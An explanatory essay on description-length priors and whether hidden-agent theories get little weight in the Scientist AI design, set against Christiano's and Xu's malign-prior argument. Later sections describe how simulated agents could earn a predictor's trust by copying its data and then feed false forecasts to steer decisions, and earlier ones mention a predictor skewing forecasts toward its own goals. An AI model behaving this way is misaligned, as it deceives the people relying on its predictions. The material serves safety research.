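# Why adding an agent to a causal theory lowers its prior probability, and when it does not

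## Description length, prior probability and agents inside a theory

The description-length argument in AI safety concerns theories that contain hidden agents. It assumes that, before any evidence comes in, a theory is less probable the more bits it takes to write down. If two theories explain the same data, but one also contains an agent with goals that nobody has observed, that theory should start out less probable because describing the agent takes extra bits. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* to defend Scientist AI, their design for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. They were responding to a worry the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2016, that priors of this kind might favour hypotheses with hidden goals.

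### Bits, codes and programs

A bit is one binary digit, a 0 or a 1. Writing something in bits requires a code, which assigns a string of bits (a codeword) to each thing one wants to write. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives an example with four letters: A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111. The stream 0111010110 can only mean ADABC, and a reader can decode each letter as soon as its last bit arrives. If A were instead 10, B were 110, C were 1 and D were 0, the stream 110 could mean B, CA or CCD.

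The good code works because no codeword is the beginning of another. Codes with this property are called prefix-free. If each codeword of length $L$ in a prefix-free code gets the weight $2^{-L}$, the weights sum to at most 1, which is known as Kraft's inequality. In the four-letter example the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

To prove this, we assign each codeword the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansions begin with that codeword. The codeword 0 gets the lower half, 10 gets the next quarter, and 110 and 111 get an eighth each. In general, a codeword of length $L$ gets an interval of length $2^{-L}$. Two intervals can overlap only if one codeword is the beginning of the other, which a prefix-free code forbids. Since the intervals don't overlap and all lie between 0 and 1, their lengths add up to at most 1.

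Without the prefix-free condition, the weights could not serve as probabilities. There are $2^L$ bit strings of length $L$, each with weight $2^{-L}$, so every length would add 1 to the total, making it infinite. We can meet the condition by putting a marker giving its length in front of each string. Bédard's better version of this method adds only about $2\log_2 L$ bits to a string of $L$ bits.

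Conversely, any probability distribution $P$ yields a valid set of codeword lengths, obtained by rounding $-\log_2 P$ up to whole numbers, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes in its background section. Choosing a code for theories is therefore almost the same as choosing each theory's prior probability.

A program is a bit string that a machine reads as instructions. Given the right program, a universal machine can run any computation that any other computer can run. If its programs are prefix-free, the weights $2^{-L}$ again sum to at most 1, and each weight is the probability that flips of a fair coin would spell out that program. The description length of a theory is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language, called the reference language. This length depends on the language, which Bengio and colleagues specify only as "some chosen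 language".

### The universal prior

A prior is a set of probabilities held before seeing the data. Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior in 1964, and Leonid Levin later gave it a rigorous form. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) states it compactly. For a string of observations $x$ and a universal machine $U$,

$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|},$$

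where the sum runs over every program $p$ whose output starts with $x$, and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. The probability that the next symbol is $a$ is then $P(xa)/P(x)$.

The universal prior sums the weights of all programs that reproduce the data, so many long programs that agree can outweigh a short one. Suppose exactly three programs reproduce the data so far. One is 10 bits long and outputs 0 next. The other two are 11 bits long and output 1 next. The shortest program predicts 0, but 0 and 1 are equally likely under the universal prior, because two weights of $2^{-11}$ add up to one of $2^{-10}$.

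One can also define the prior by summing over probabilistic hypotheses instead of programs, weighting each hypothesis by the length of its shortest description. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

Nobody can compute the universal prior, because that would mean running infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows that no computable method, however much computing time it has, can eventually predict every computable pattern. For any such method, one can build a sequence by computing the method's probabilities at each step and choosing a symbol to which it gives a probability of one half or less. That sequence is computable, but the method never learns to predict it. Real systems can therefore at best approximate the universal prior, and Sterkenburg doubts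 that it deserves to be called "universal".

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule says how probabilities should change with evidence. For comparing two theories A and B, the convenient version uses odds. The odds after the data (the posterior odds) equal the odds before the data times the ratio of likelihoods, where a theory's likelihood is the probability it gives to the data actually observed. With priors of $2^{-L}$,

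$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = 2^{\,L_B-L_A}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}.$$

Suppose theory A, that a coin is fair, takes 100 bits to state, and theory B, that it always lands heads, takes 103 bits. The prior odds are $2^3$, or 8 to 1, in favour of A. If the coin then lands heads four times, that result has probability 1/16 under A and 1 under B, so the posterior odds of A to B are 8 × 1/16 = 1/2, and B is now twice as probable as A. Each head shifts the odds towards B by one bit, so four heads more than offset B's three extra bits of length. A single tail would have reduced B's probability to zero.

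If both theories give the data the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however much data there is.

Sterkenburg proves a related bound for mixtures, which are predictors that average over many theories by weight. A predictor's log loss, which measures its errors, is the sum of $-\log_2$ of the probabilities it gave to what happened. The mixture's total log loss never exceeds that of any theory in it by more than $-\log_2$ of that theory's starting weight. For a theory of $L$ bits, this limit is $L$ bits, however many predictions the mixture makes. A low prior is therefore only a limited disadvantage, and a long theory that predicts better will eventually overtake a short one.

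Evidence cannot raise a prior of exactly zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a prior spread evenly over every possible fraction of black ravens between 0 and 1. The hypothesis that all ravens are black then has probability zero, even after a million black ravens have been observed. The universal prior avoids this problem by giving every computable hypothesis some weight, including those with hidden agents. A length penalty can therefore make such a hypothesis improbable but cannot exclude it.

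### Causal theories and their length

A causal theory consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism that computes it from its direct causes and some noise. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) writes each mechanism as $X_j = f_j(PA_j, N_j)$, where $PA_j$ stands for the direct causes ("parents") of $X_j$ and the noise terms $N_j$ are independent of each other. Arrows drawn from causes to their effects never form a loop.

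The textbook example has three variables, each either true or false: it is raining, the sprinkler is on, the grass is wet. Rain affects the sprinkler, which is usually off in wet weather, and both affect the grass. Writing this theory down requires listing each variable's causes and the probabilities that make up its mechanism. Lam and Bacchus (2013; the paper dates from 1993) give a formula for the length in *Using Causal Information and Local Measures to Learn Bayesian Networks*. Naming one cause out of $n$ variables takes $\log_2 n$ bits, about 1.6 here, and each probability takes a fixed number of bits, say 8.

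| Variable | Direct causes | Probabilities to store | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | none | 1 | 8.0 |
| Sprinkler | rain | 2 | 17.6 |
| Wet grass | rain, sprinkler | 4 | 35.2 |
| Whole theory | | 7 | about 61 |

The sprinkler needs two probabilities, one for rainy days and one for dry days. The grass needs four, one for each combination of rain and sprinkler.

Without the arrow from rain to sprinkler, the sprinkler needs a single probability and no list of causes, and the theory shrinks to about 51 bits. The arrow adds 9.6 bits, so under a prior of $2^{-L}$ the theory with the arrow starts out 768 times less probable than the theory without it. Data can make up the difference. If knowing the weather shortens the record of what the sprinkler did by a tenth of a bit a day, on average, then 96 days of records are enough. Apart from rounding, adding up the lengths of theory and data in this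 way is Bayes' rule in logarithms. Lam and Bacchus apply the same calculation to whole networks, searching for the one that minimises the length of the network plus the length of the data encoded with its help.

Janzing and Schölkopf replace the table of probabilities with the shortest program for each mechanism. They call the sum of these lengths the total complexity of the causal model, and note that it can be read as a Bayesian prior. Length can then separate theories that fit the data equally well. In one of their examples, a two-valued variable X shifts the centre of the bell curve from which Y is drawn. If X causes Y, the theory includes the curve's position, its width and the size of the shift only once. If Y causes X, the theory needs those numbers to describe the two-humped distribution of Y, and combinations of them again to describe how X depends on Y. Both theories produce exactly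 the same statistics, but the second is longer. The argument about hidden agents also needs description length to separate theories that fit equally well, since a hidden agent may not affect the data.

### Agents, and agents inside the world

Decision theory describes a rational agent as something that acts as though it had beliefs and preferences, and that picks the actions with the best expected results. Bengio and colleagues loosen this description into three properties, each of which comes in degrees. An agent has options (affordances), preferences between outcomes (goal-directedness), and enough knowledge and reasoning (intelligence) to choose between its options based on those preferences.

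Their examples include a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no options, and a chess program, which has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to match observed frequencies has no goal, but one that artificially gives double weight to one class does have a preference.

A timer that runs a sprinkler every morning unless a sensor detects rain is not much of an agent, but a gardener who wants a green lawn and a small water bill, and who reads the forecast before deciding, clearly is. A causal theory could describe the gardener by listing the options, scoring the outcomes and adding a procedure that finds the option with the best score. These extra bits are an agentic addition. They are unnecessary if the gardener only ever turns the sprinkler on when it is dry, because the two probabilities in the table then predict the sprinkler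 just as well. The plain theory is the one that explains the same data without the addition.

An agent is embedded when it is part of the world that the theory describes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy acts in the real world and is part of it. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than the world she reasons about, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same kind of stuff as everything else. Much of the standard theory of rational action is about agents like Alexei.

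Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) formalise the contrast in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes, which include the agent's own behaviour as well as its surroundings, and the prior favours universes with short descriptions. They show that a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents, because the same piece of program can be used for several agents.

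An agent embedded in a causal theory is a variable, or a cluster of variables, with causes and effects like any other. The theory must include a description of the agent, which takes bits.

### Three things "agentic theory" can mean

The phrase "agentic theory" is ambiguous, and arguments about hidden agents go wrong easily if its meanings run together.

An agentic theory can be one that models ordinary agents. A theory of a garden that includes the gardener is agentic in this sense, and so is nearly any theory of an economy or an election. This is no cause for alarm, since people exist and a theory that leaves them out will usually predict badly. Bengio and colleagues stress that the modeller need not be an agent to model one.

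It can also mean a hidden-agent theory, in which an unobserved agent with goals helps to produce the data. For example, a neighbour might secretly adjust the rain gauge's readings so that the sprinkler waters the neighbour's hedge. The readings may look normal for years. Christiano worries about hypotheses of this type on a much larger scale.

It can also mean that the predictor itself has goals. In this case the gauge reads correctly, but the program that forecasts the weather prefers some outcomes to others and skews its forecasts to bring them about. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from LawZero, the organisation building the system, addresses this case when it argues that a randomly initialised network will not be an agent, because a lasting goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, which chance is unlikely to produce. This argument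 also makes agency improbable, but it concerns the starting state of a network, not the number of bits in a theory.

A predictor may have goals of its own, or it may give weight to a theory that contains a hidden agent, in which case its forecasts will partly be what that agent wanted them to be. Either danger can occur without the other, so evidence against one is not automatically evidence against the other.

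Strictly, the description-length argument applies only to theories that contain hidden agents. Bengio and colleagues extend it towards the predictor by arguing that the neural network, which has to approximate the calculation, has no computing power to spare for long-term plans. But a trained network is a large set of numerical weights, and training does not set them by writing out theories and counting their bits. Applying the argument to the network requires a further premise about which weights training tends to produce.

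## The argument that a hidden agent makes a theory longer and less probable

Scientist AI keeps its theories about the world separate from the neural network that uses them to answer questions, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues can make an argument about the theories alone. They argue that theories with hidden agents will get very little weight in the calculation the network learns to approximate.

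### How Scientist AI weighs theories

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The answer to each question is the probability of a statement Y given some conditions X. For example, X might be "the grass is wet" and Y "it rained last night". The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.

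A theory consists of statements in ordinary or formal language and claims about which of them cause which. Some of the statements can be about things nobody has observed. The system has to allow this because people often ask about such things, like what causes a disease or what a speaker really believes. But a hidden agent is also an unobserved cause, so a theory can include one too.

The world model's target is the Bayesian posterior, with a prior that halves for every extra bit of a theory's length. Bengio had already proposed a prior of this kind in the 2024 piece *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, with computer programs as the hypotheses. Neither version sets a maximum length, because a limit might exclude the correct theory.

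The inference machine is meant to output the average of all the theories' answers, weighted by the theories' posterior probabilities. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the plan is to train neural networks to approximate it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried the relevant training methods only on narrow subjects with short theories, and that nobody has yet shown the methods scale.

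The length penalty applies only to the theory, not to the inference needed to work out its consequences. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues illustrate this division with the board game Go. Its rules, which correspond to the theory, fit on a page of code, although playing at a human level takes a large neural network. The equations of physics are also short, but working out what they imply for a large molecule takes an enormous amount of computation. If good theories of the world are similarly compact, a hidden agent with elaborate plans would add noticeably to their length.

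Averaging predictions across theories also limits a hidden agent's effect, because a theory's influence on a weighted average cannot exceed its weight. Suppose the plain theory gives a 5% probability that some action will cause harm, and a hidden-agent theory with 1/1,024 of the plain theory's weight gives 0%. The weighted average is 4.995%, barely below the plain theory's 5%. Ordinary training, by contrast, often settles on one explanation that fits the data and ignores others that fit equally well. A learner trained this way might settle on a hidden-agent theory, since nothing in its objective penalizes one that fits.

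### The two penalties

The argument takes up three paragraphs in section 3.7.6 of the 2025 paper. It comes last in a series of precautions against unwanted agency. Most of the other precautions, such as training on a fixed dataset and keeping no memory between questions, aim to stop the predictor from acquiring goals. Section 3.7.6 deals with hypotheses that "not only explain the data but also encode hidden directives or goals", a worry that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues credit to Christiano.

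They give two reasons to think that such hypotheses will have little weight. The first is that they are longer. The world model's theories are sparse, meaning that each variable has only a few direct causes, and putting an agent with goals into such a theory requires adding bits to its causal mechanisms. Ten extra bits divide the theory's prior by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Elaborate agentic behaviour would probably need many more than ten. Twenty bits divide the prior by about a million, and a hundred by about $10^{30}$.

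Ten bits is very little, since a single character of ordinary computer text takes eight. In Lam and Bacchus's coding scheme, naming one direct cause in a theory with 1,024 variables takes ten bits. So an agent that watches one more variable than the plain mechanism does adds ten bits to the theory, not counting the bits needed to describe its goal.

Sparsity strengthens this reasoning, because agents tend to respond to many things. In the same scheme, the wet grass, with two causes, needed 4 probabilities, while a mechanism with ten true-or-false causes needs 1,024, or 8,192 bits. A gardener who checks ten things before turning on the sprinkler would take far more bits to describe than a timer with a rain sensor, unless a rule such as "keep the lawn green" can replace the table of probabilities.

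The ten bits are only an illustration, and section 3.7.6 contains no estimate of how many bits an agent would really add. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) puts numbers on agency with an example from Go. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows.) If one move in a hundred is good, and winning takes a hundred good moves, random play wins with probability $10^{-200}$, which corresponds to about 664 bits. That number measures how rare winning play is among random play. The shortest program that plays well could have a very different length.

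The other reason is that each change that adds agentic behaviour to a causal theory may lower its likelihood by making its predictions worse. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues support this by pointing to limits on computing power. The inference network has limited size, training time and time for each question. If it also has to work out a complicated plan for taking over the world, it will have less capacity left for accurate predictions.

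An earlier part of the 2025 paper explains how this point about the network bears on a theory's likelihood. In practice, the system may have to use the inference network to estimate how well each theory fits the data. If working out a theory's predictions requires simulating a clever planner, the network will probably do it badly and underestimate the theory's likelihood. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why a system with limited computing power would prefer approximate chemical theories to the equations of quantum physics for large molecules. The equations are more general, but they take too much computation to use.

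So this part of the penalty applies to any theory that takes a lot of work to use, whether or not it contains a hidden agent. For example, it would apply to a theory of a stock market with thousands of real, scheming traders.

The two penalties multiply. Let $k$ be the number of extra bits that describe the agent, and let $d$ be the number of bits by which the hidden-agent theory predicts the data worse than the plain theory does. Then

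$$\frac{P(\text{hidden-agent theory}\mid D)}{P(\text{plain theory}\mid D)} = 2^{-k}\times 2^{-d} = 2^{-(k+d)}.$$

Suppose the agent takes ten bits to describe and lowers the theory's accuracy by a hundredth of a bit per observation. After 1,000 observations, the total accuracy loss $d$ is also ten bits, and the odds against the hidden-agent theory are about a million to one. After 10,000 observations, $d$ is 100 bits. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call this combination of added length and lost accuracy a "double penalty".

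The length penalty stays the same however much data arrives, but the likelihood penalty depends on what the agent does. If the agent behaves exactly as the plain theory predicts, $d$ stays at zero. If the agent helps explain the data, $d$ is negative and offsets some of the extra length.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier paper on using Bayesian predictions to block dangerous actions, contains a case where $d$ is zero. It compares the theory that the data show when harm has occurred with the theory that they show when harm has been recorded. As long as the recording process works, the two theories make identical predictions, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds. If the recording process ever fails, the evidence will on average favour the second theory, because the data come from the records. Similarly, until a hidden agent acts, only the prior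 counts against the theory that includes it.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues write that a hidden agenda of this kind "seems difficult", and that "more research is needed to understand this threat model".

### Premises and assumptions

Written out as numbered premises, with the assumption behind each, the argument runs as follows.

1. A causal theory's prior probability is proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is its length in bits. This assumes a fixed and neutral language, one that favours neither theories with hidden agents nor theories without them.
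2. A hidden-agent theory is a plain theory plus $k$ extra bits that describe the agent. This assumes that the agent is an addition to a theory that works without it.
3. The number $k$ is much larger than ten. This assumes that the theory does not already contain the agent's parts, such as a procedure for making plans.
4. The extra bits do not improve the theory's predictions, and they may well make them worse. This assumes that the agent explains nothing in the data that the plain theory leaves unexplained.
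5. The posterior probability of the hidden-agent theory is therefore at most $2^{-k}$ times that of the plain theory, and hidden agents have almost no influence on the system's answers. The last step assumes that comparing one theory with one other theory shows how much weight hidden-agent theories have altogether.

Given the assumptions, the conclusion follows by arithmetic, so any disagreement has to be about the assumptions.

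The neighbour who secretly adjusts the rain gauge fits the second premise well. Deleting the neighbour leaves a shorter theory of rain and gauges that still works. But a theory that states some simple laws of nature, from which living things and eventually agents develop, has no passage about agents to delete. Christiano's worry is about this kind of theory.

The assumption about the agent's parts is doubtful for any theory of human affairs. Such a theory has to describe people, who have goals and make plans, so it will already contain most of what a hidden agent needs. Bengio himself pointed out in 2024 that a theory is shorter if it can build on existing concepts. In his example, an established human theory might need only as many bits as it takes to give its place in an encyclopedia. The same would apply to agents. If a theory can refer to any of a million existing concepts in 20 bits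 each, a hidden agent might take 20 bits for "planner", 20 for its goal and 10 for the variable it controls. Those 50 bits are far fewer than it would take to write a planner from scratch, but they still divide the prior by about $10^{15}$.

The step from one theory to all theories is a bigger problem, in my reading of the arithmetic, than the number of bits.

There are 1,024 strings of ten bits. If each one described a different hidden agent, the resulting theories would each have 1/1,024 of the plain theory's weight, and together they would weigh as much as the plain theory. If only one string in a hundred described an agent, the hidden-agent theories together would have about a hundredth of the plain theory's weight. The same holds for additions of 50 or 500 bits, because every extra bit halves the weight of each theory but doubles the number of possible additions. For additions of a given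 length, the total weight therefore depends on what share of them describe agents that fit the data. That share may well be tiny, since most strings of bits describe nothing coherent, but this doesn't follow from the ten-bit example.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call the choice of a language for theories important, and say it remains open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories. Natural language, one of the options they mention, has short words for agents and what they want. "A thief took it" is a very short explanation of a missing bicycle, although a thief is complicated. Whether describing a hidden agent takes 50 bits or 50,000 depends partly on whether the language has such words.

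### The 2026 restatement

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) include a version of the argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, as part of a longer, more mathematical case for Scientist AI. They want a broad, neutral prior, and in Remark 3.9 they give one biased towards short causal models as an example. Under a broad prior, they expect the mechanisms that could support a difficult harmful plan to fill only a small part of the space of models, because most mechanisms lack the coordinated structure such a plan needs.

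This version is better suited to the problem of many theories because it concerns the share of model space that dangerous mechanisms occupy. It is also narrower, since it doesn't cover hidden agents with harmless aims or those whose plans need little coordination. Bengio and colleagues describe the small share as an intuition, not a result derived from the prior, and use it to motivate their later assumptions about how rare dangerous predictors are.

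In Remark 3.12, theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, so that the system can express at least one correct theory. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with its length, but every causal model has a prior above zero.

A further change in the 2026 paper makes the original argument harder to apply. In the 2025 version, a theory is a collection of mechanisms, and an agent is extra bits in some of them. The 2026 paper has too many variables to list, so Bengio and colleagues treat a causal model as a computer program that takes a variable and produces its mechanism. If a theory lists its mechanisms one by one, an agent that involves fifty of them requires changes to all fifty. But a short program can produce fifty complicated mechanisms from a single rule, so little can be inferred from its length about how complicated the mechanisms are, or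 whether some of them together form an agent.

Bengio put the role of length more simply in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast. He said the training objective is lowest for "the predictor that fits the data and has a small description length". Taken literally, the remark is about the length of the predictor, whereas the argument in the papers is about the length of theories. These lengths can differ greatly, as in Go, where the rules are short but a good player is a huge network. The remark makes more sense as shorthand for a predictor that gives most weight to short theories that fit the data. A network that approximates such a predictor need not be short itself, and the length penalty on theories does not directly limit what the network's weights contain.

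In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also offer a fallback in case a hidden-agent theory gains a lot of weight. They argue that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent, much as a detective can understand a murderer. If such a theory came to dominate, people could find out by asking the system to explain the data. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly expect goals to be harder to hide in a system that has to spell out its causal reasoning. A hidden-agent theory would also predict the harm its agent intends to do, which would make the system more likely to withhold dangerous answers.

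This works well for the neighbour and the rain gauge. A theory that includes the neighbour predicts the tampering, so anyone who asks about it will get a warning. It works less well if the hidden agent chooses the data that the theory predicts, as in the cases that worry Christiano. The agent then controls the theory's forecasts, and if it wanted people to take a harmful action, it could make the theory forecast that the action is safe. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper does not cover this case, because it measures danger using the posterior's own probabilities. If a hidden agent has corrupted those probabilities, a network that matches them perfectly will reproduce the error.

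## The argument that short theories can contain agents at no extra cost

In the 2016 post *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Paul Christiano described a kind of hidden-agent theory whose text contains no agent. The text states only the laws and starting conditions of some simple universe, and agents then develop there much as people developed here. Christiano argued that such theories probably make up the largest part of the universal prior whenever someone uses it for a meaningful decision, and that the agents in them would have reasons to manipulate its predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out this argument, called the malign prior argument, in more detail and answers several objections.

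### What a program's length pays for

John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. These rules, plus a list of the cells alive at the start, determine everything that happens on the grid.

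The list of starting cells can be very short. In Conway's Game of Life, one pattern of only ten live cells grows without end. A program that runs this pattern for a trillion steps is barely longer than one that runs it for ten, since only the number of steps differs and many large numbers have short descriptions. The extra computing time doesn't lower the program's universal prior probability either. The program has to specify only its rules and starting conditions, so whatever they produce adds nothing to its length. Likewise, a complete theory of our physics would imply the existence of every person who has ever lived without mentioning people.

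Xu estimates the length of the shortest program that could produce intelligent life. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu takes the shortest version and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern (an 8-by-8 square of cells, at one bit each) and 2 bytes for a rule about which cell to read and how often. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. Nobody knows whether any 8-by-8 pattern leads to intelligent life, so the 8 bytes are a guess. But the estimate includes no bytes for minds, goals or plans, and a better estimate wouldn't include any either.

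Pointing to one of the things a theory implies does take extra bits. The universal prior predicts a particular string of data, such as the feed from one camera, so a theory of our universe also has to specify where that feed is. If there are $10^{24}$ planets, specifying one of them takes about 80 bits. Specifying one second in the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang takes about 59 more. The theory must then specify which camera it is and how its electrical signals turn into 0s and 1s. A place with some striking feature might have a shorter description, but an ordinary camera on an ordinary planet probably doesn't. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Xu's essay, calls the part of a theory that connects a world to the predictor's own observations a bridge rule. She thinks hidden-agent theories end up more probable because they need fewer bits for this rule.

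### How the inhabitants could shape the predictions

Suppose a civilisation in one of these simple universes lasts long enough to work out its laws of physics completely, and finds that they are very short when written in some programming language. Its members can conclude that if anyone uses a universal prior based on that language, the prior will give considerable weight to programs that run their universe. Such a program's output depends on which part of the universe it reads, and the civilisation controls many parts.

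Anyone who computes the universal prior has to work out what each program outputs, which includes working out what the inhabitants do. The inhabitants therefore influence the prior by doing something that the calculation will reproduce, and no signal has to pass between the two universes.

Xu illustrates this with our universe. One possible program simulates it and, every hour from 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could move iron to make the program output any message they liked. This program is long and has almost no weight, so a civilisation that wanted influence would look for the simplest places from which a program might read. In the Game of Life, these might be the cells that were alive at the start. An output channel is a place the inhabitants can control, together with the rule for reading it.

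To decide what to send, the civilisation studies which other civilisations could exist, looks for those that base important decisions on the universal prior, and works out what data they would feed into it. It then writes those data into the channel. A program that reads the channel now predicts the users' data correctly, so it keeps its weight while mistaken theories lose theirs. Later, at a time it chooses, the civilisation writes something false. If the users are deciding which computer program to run next, for example, a false prediction could lead them to run one that serves the civilisation's goals.

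The shortest way to predict the output of a camera on Earth could involve a different universe. Xu compares this to a loophole in an invented version of the programming language Python, in which programmers must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. Python has a command that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything in the invented language is to type that command with each letter repeated ten times and put ordinary Python in the quotation marks. If the invented language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them all.

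### Adding up the bits

A plain theory loses weight because it must specify our laws and locate our data, while the rival loses weight because it must specify different laws and an output channel. The rival loses further weight because the inhabitants of only a share $w$ of such universes would carry out the plan, and because they would divide their effort equally among $N$ data streams.

| | Plain theory | Rival |
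|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | $\ell_{\text{ours}}$ | $\ell_{\text{theirs}}$ |
| Where to read the data | $\ell_{\text{loc}}$ | $\ell_{\text{chan}}$ |
| Inhabitants who carry out the plan | none | $\log_2(1/w)$ |
| Effort spread over many targets | none | $\log_2 N$ |

The entries in the last two rows are shares converted into bits. If one universe in a thousand contains a civilisation that tries, specifying such a universe takes about ten more bits than specifying one without that requirement. If the civilisation divides its channels among a million targets, one channel in a million carries our data, and specifying that channel takes another 20 bits.

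While the rival copies our data accurately, both theories have the same likelihood, and the odds between them stay at

$$\frac{P(\text{rival})}{P(\text{plain})}=2^{\,(\ell_{\text{ours}}+\ell_{\text{loc}})-(\ell_{\text{theirs}}+\ell_{\text{chan}}+\log_2(1/w)+\log_2 N)}.$$

The $k$ extra bits for the agentic addition in the argument of section 3.7.6 do not appear in this formula. Xu discusses a very similar objection, that a program which predicts correctly and later turns malign must be longer than one that just keeps predicting correctly. This would be true if the program contained an instruction to turn. But the inhabitants decide to turn, and their decision follows from the same laws and starting conditions as everything else they do. Agency can still carry a penalty, since $w$ may be small, but the penalty depends on how often civilisations behave this way, not on how complicated a planner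 is to describe.

If the two universes have equally short laws, those terms cancel, and the result depends mostly on $\ell_{\text{loc}}$, $\ell_{\text{chan}}$ and $N$. With invented figures of 400 bits for either set of laws, 250 to locate our data, 60 for the channel and 10 for the share that tries, the plain theory is 650 bits long. If there are a trillion targets, $\log_2 N$ is 40, so the rival is 510 bits long and $2^{140}$ times more probable than the plain theory. If there are $10^{60}$ targets, $\log_2 N$ is 199, so the rival is 669 bits long and the plain theory is about 500,000 times more probable.

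The rival theory can be shorter because the civilisation finds its targets by research, and research that happens inside a program adds nothing to the program's length. The plain theory has to single out our camera from every place in the universe that a program could read, while the civilisation only has to choose among data streams worth manipulating. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours a given civilisation, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand matters enough to influence. By these guesses, a civilisation that ignores all the other cases saves 30 to 40 bits. This saving is called the anthropic update.

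Xu also points out that the observations leading up to any important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, so a 16-byte universe is tiny by comparison. This settles little, because both theories have to account for the same megabyte and only the difference between their lengths affects the odds.

### A competitor without agents

The rival also competes with theories other than the plain one. Michael Cohen, who later co-wrote the Scientist AI papers, argued in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021) that a program could make the anthropic update without containing any agents. It would search possible universes for data on which important decisions depend, and output those data. This program would save as many bits as the civilisation does and would never become malign. Both would need the same number of bits to pick out our camera from all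 the important data streams, so this would not affect the comparison.

In an exchange with Christiano under the post, Cohen estimated what remains. The estimate for the agents included 18 bits for a universe in which they arise, 18 for a program that outputs nothing before they are ready, and 40 for their guessing correctly which channel to use. Their deciding to send important data streams added 15 bits, and their deciding to turn malign added 5. The total was 96 bits, compared with 30 for the program without agents, which would therefore have $2^{66}$ times as much weight. Cohen's ranges were wide, adding up to between 47 and 277 bits for the agents and running from 18 to 100 for the program without them. But Cohen expected the estimates to err in the same direction, in which case the program without agents would still have more weight.

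Christiano thought that Cohen should have treated the first three items as a single program that searches possible universes for a pattern that a civilisation could create on purpose. Such a pattern might be very simple to specify, like whatever the highest-energy events in the universe spell out, whereas "data on which an important decision depends" is much harder to define in code. Christiano also noted that the last two items together imply that only one civilisation in a million tries to influence the prior, and found this "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible". Cohen then lowered the 40 bits to 25, which still leaves the direct program ahead by 51 bits.

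These figures describe programs that nobody has written, so they cannot show which side is right, but they show what each side thinks the question is. Cohen, the sceptic, allowed only 18 bits for agents to arise, apart from a small overhead that any program needs. Nearly all of Cohen's case depends on the other items, which concern whether the agents could and would use the channel.

### Could the inhabitants control the output?

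Cohen first argued that agents living inside a machine's computation could not control its output. In Cohen's model, a machine computes on work tapes and writes its results on a separate output tape that it can never read. The inhabitants live on the work tapes, so nothing they observe depends on the output. For example, a machine might have 80 output instructions, each of which can be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". That gives $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. For every machine that writes 1 in some situation, there is an equally probable one that writes 0, so the inhabitants seem unable to make a 1 more likely than a 0.

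Christiano replied that the inhabitants send the data observed so far followed by the prediction they want, rather than a single bit. Suppose the user of the prior has observed 0100, and the inhabitants want the next prediction to be 1. They encode 01001. A machine that flips every bit will output 10110, which is ruled out because its first digit already disagrees with the user's data. Any machine that reads their message and still matches the data will predict 1, so the inhabitants don't need to learn which machines these are, and they never do.

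Most ways of reading a universe will miss both the message and any particular camera on Earth, so the comparison depends on which of the two a larger share of short reading rules will pick up. The inhabitants have an advantage because they can choose the most convenient place to write and use many places at once, whereas the people who built the camera weren't trying to make it easy for a program to find. Christiano acknowledged that the inhabitants also have one disadvantage, which is that they act late in their universe's history, when it contains many other things a program might read.

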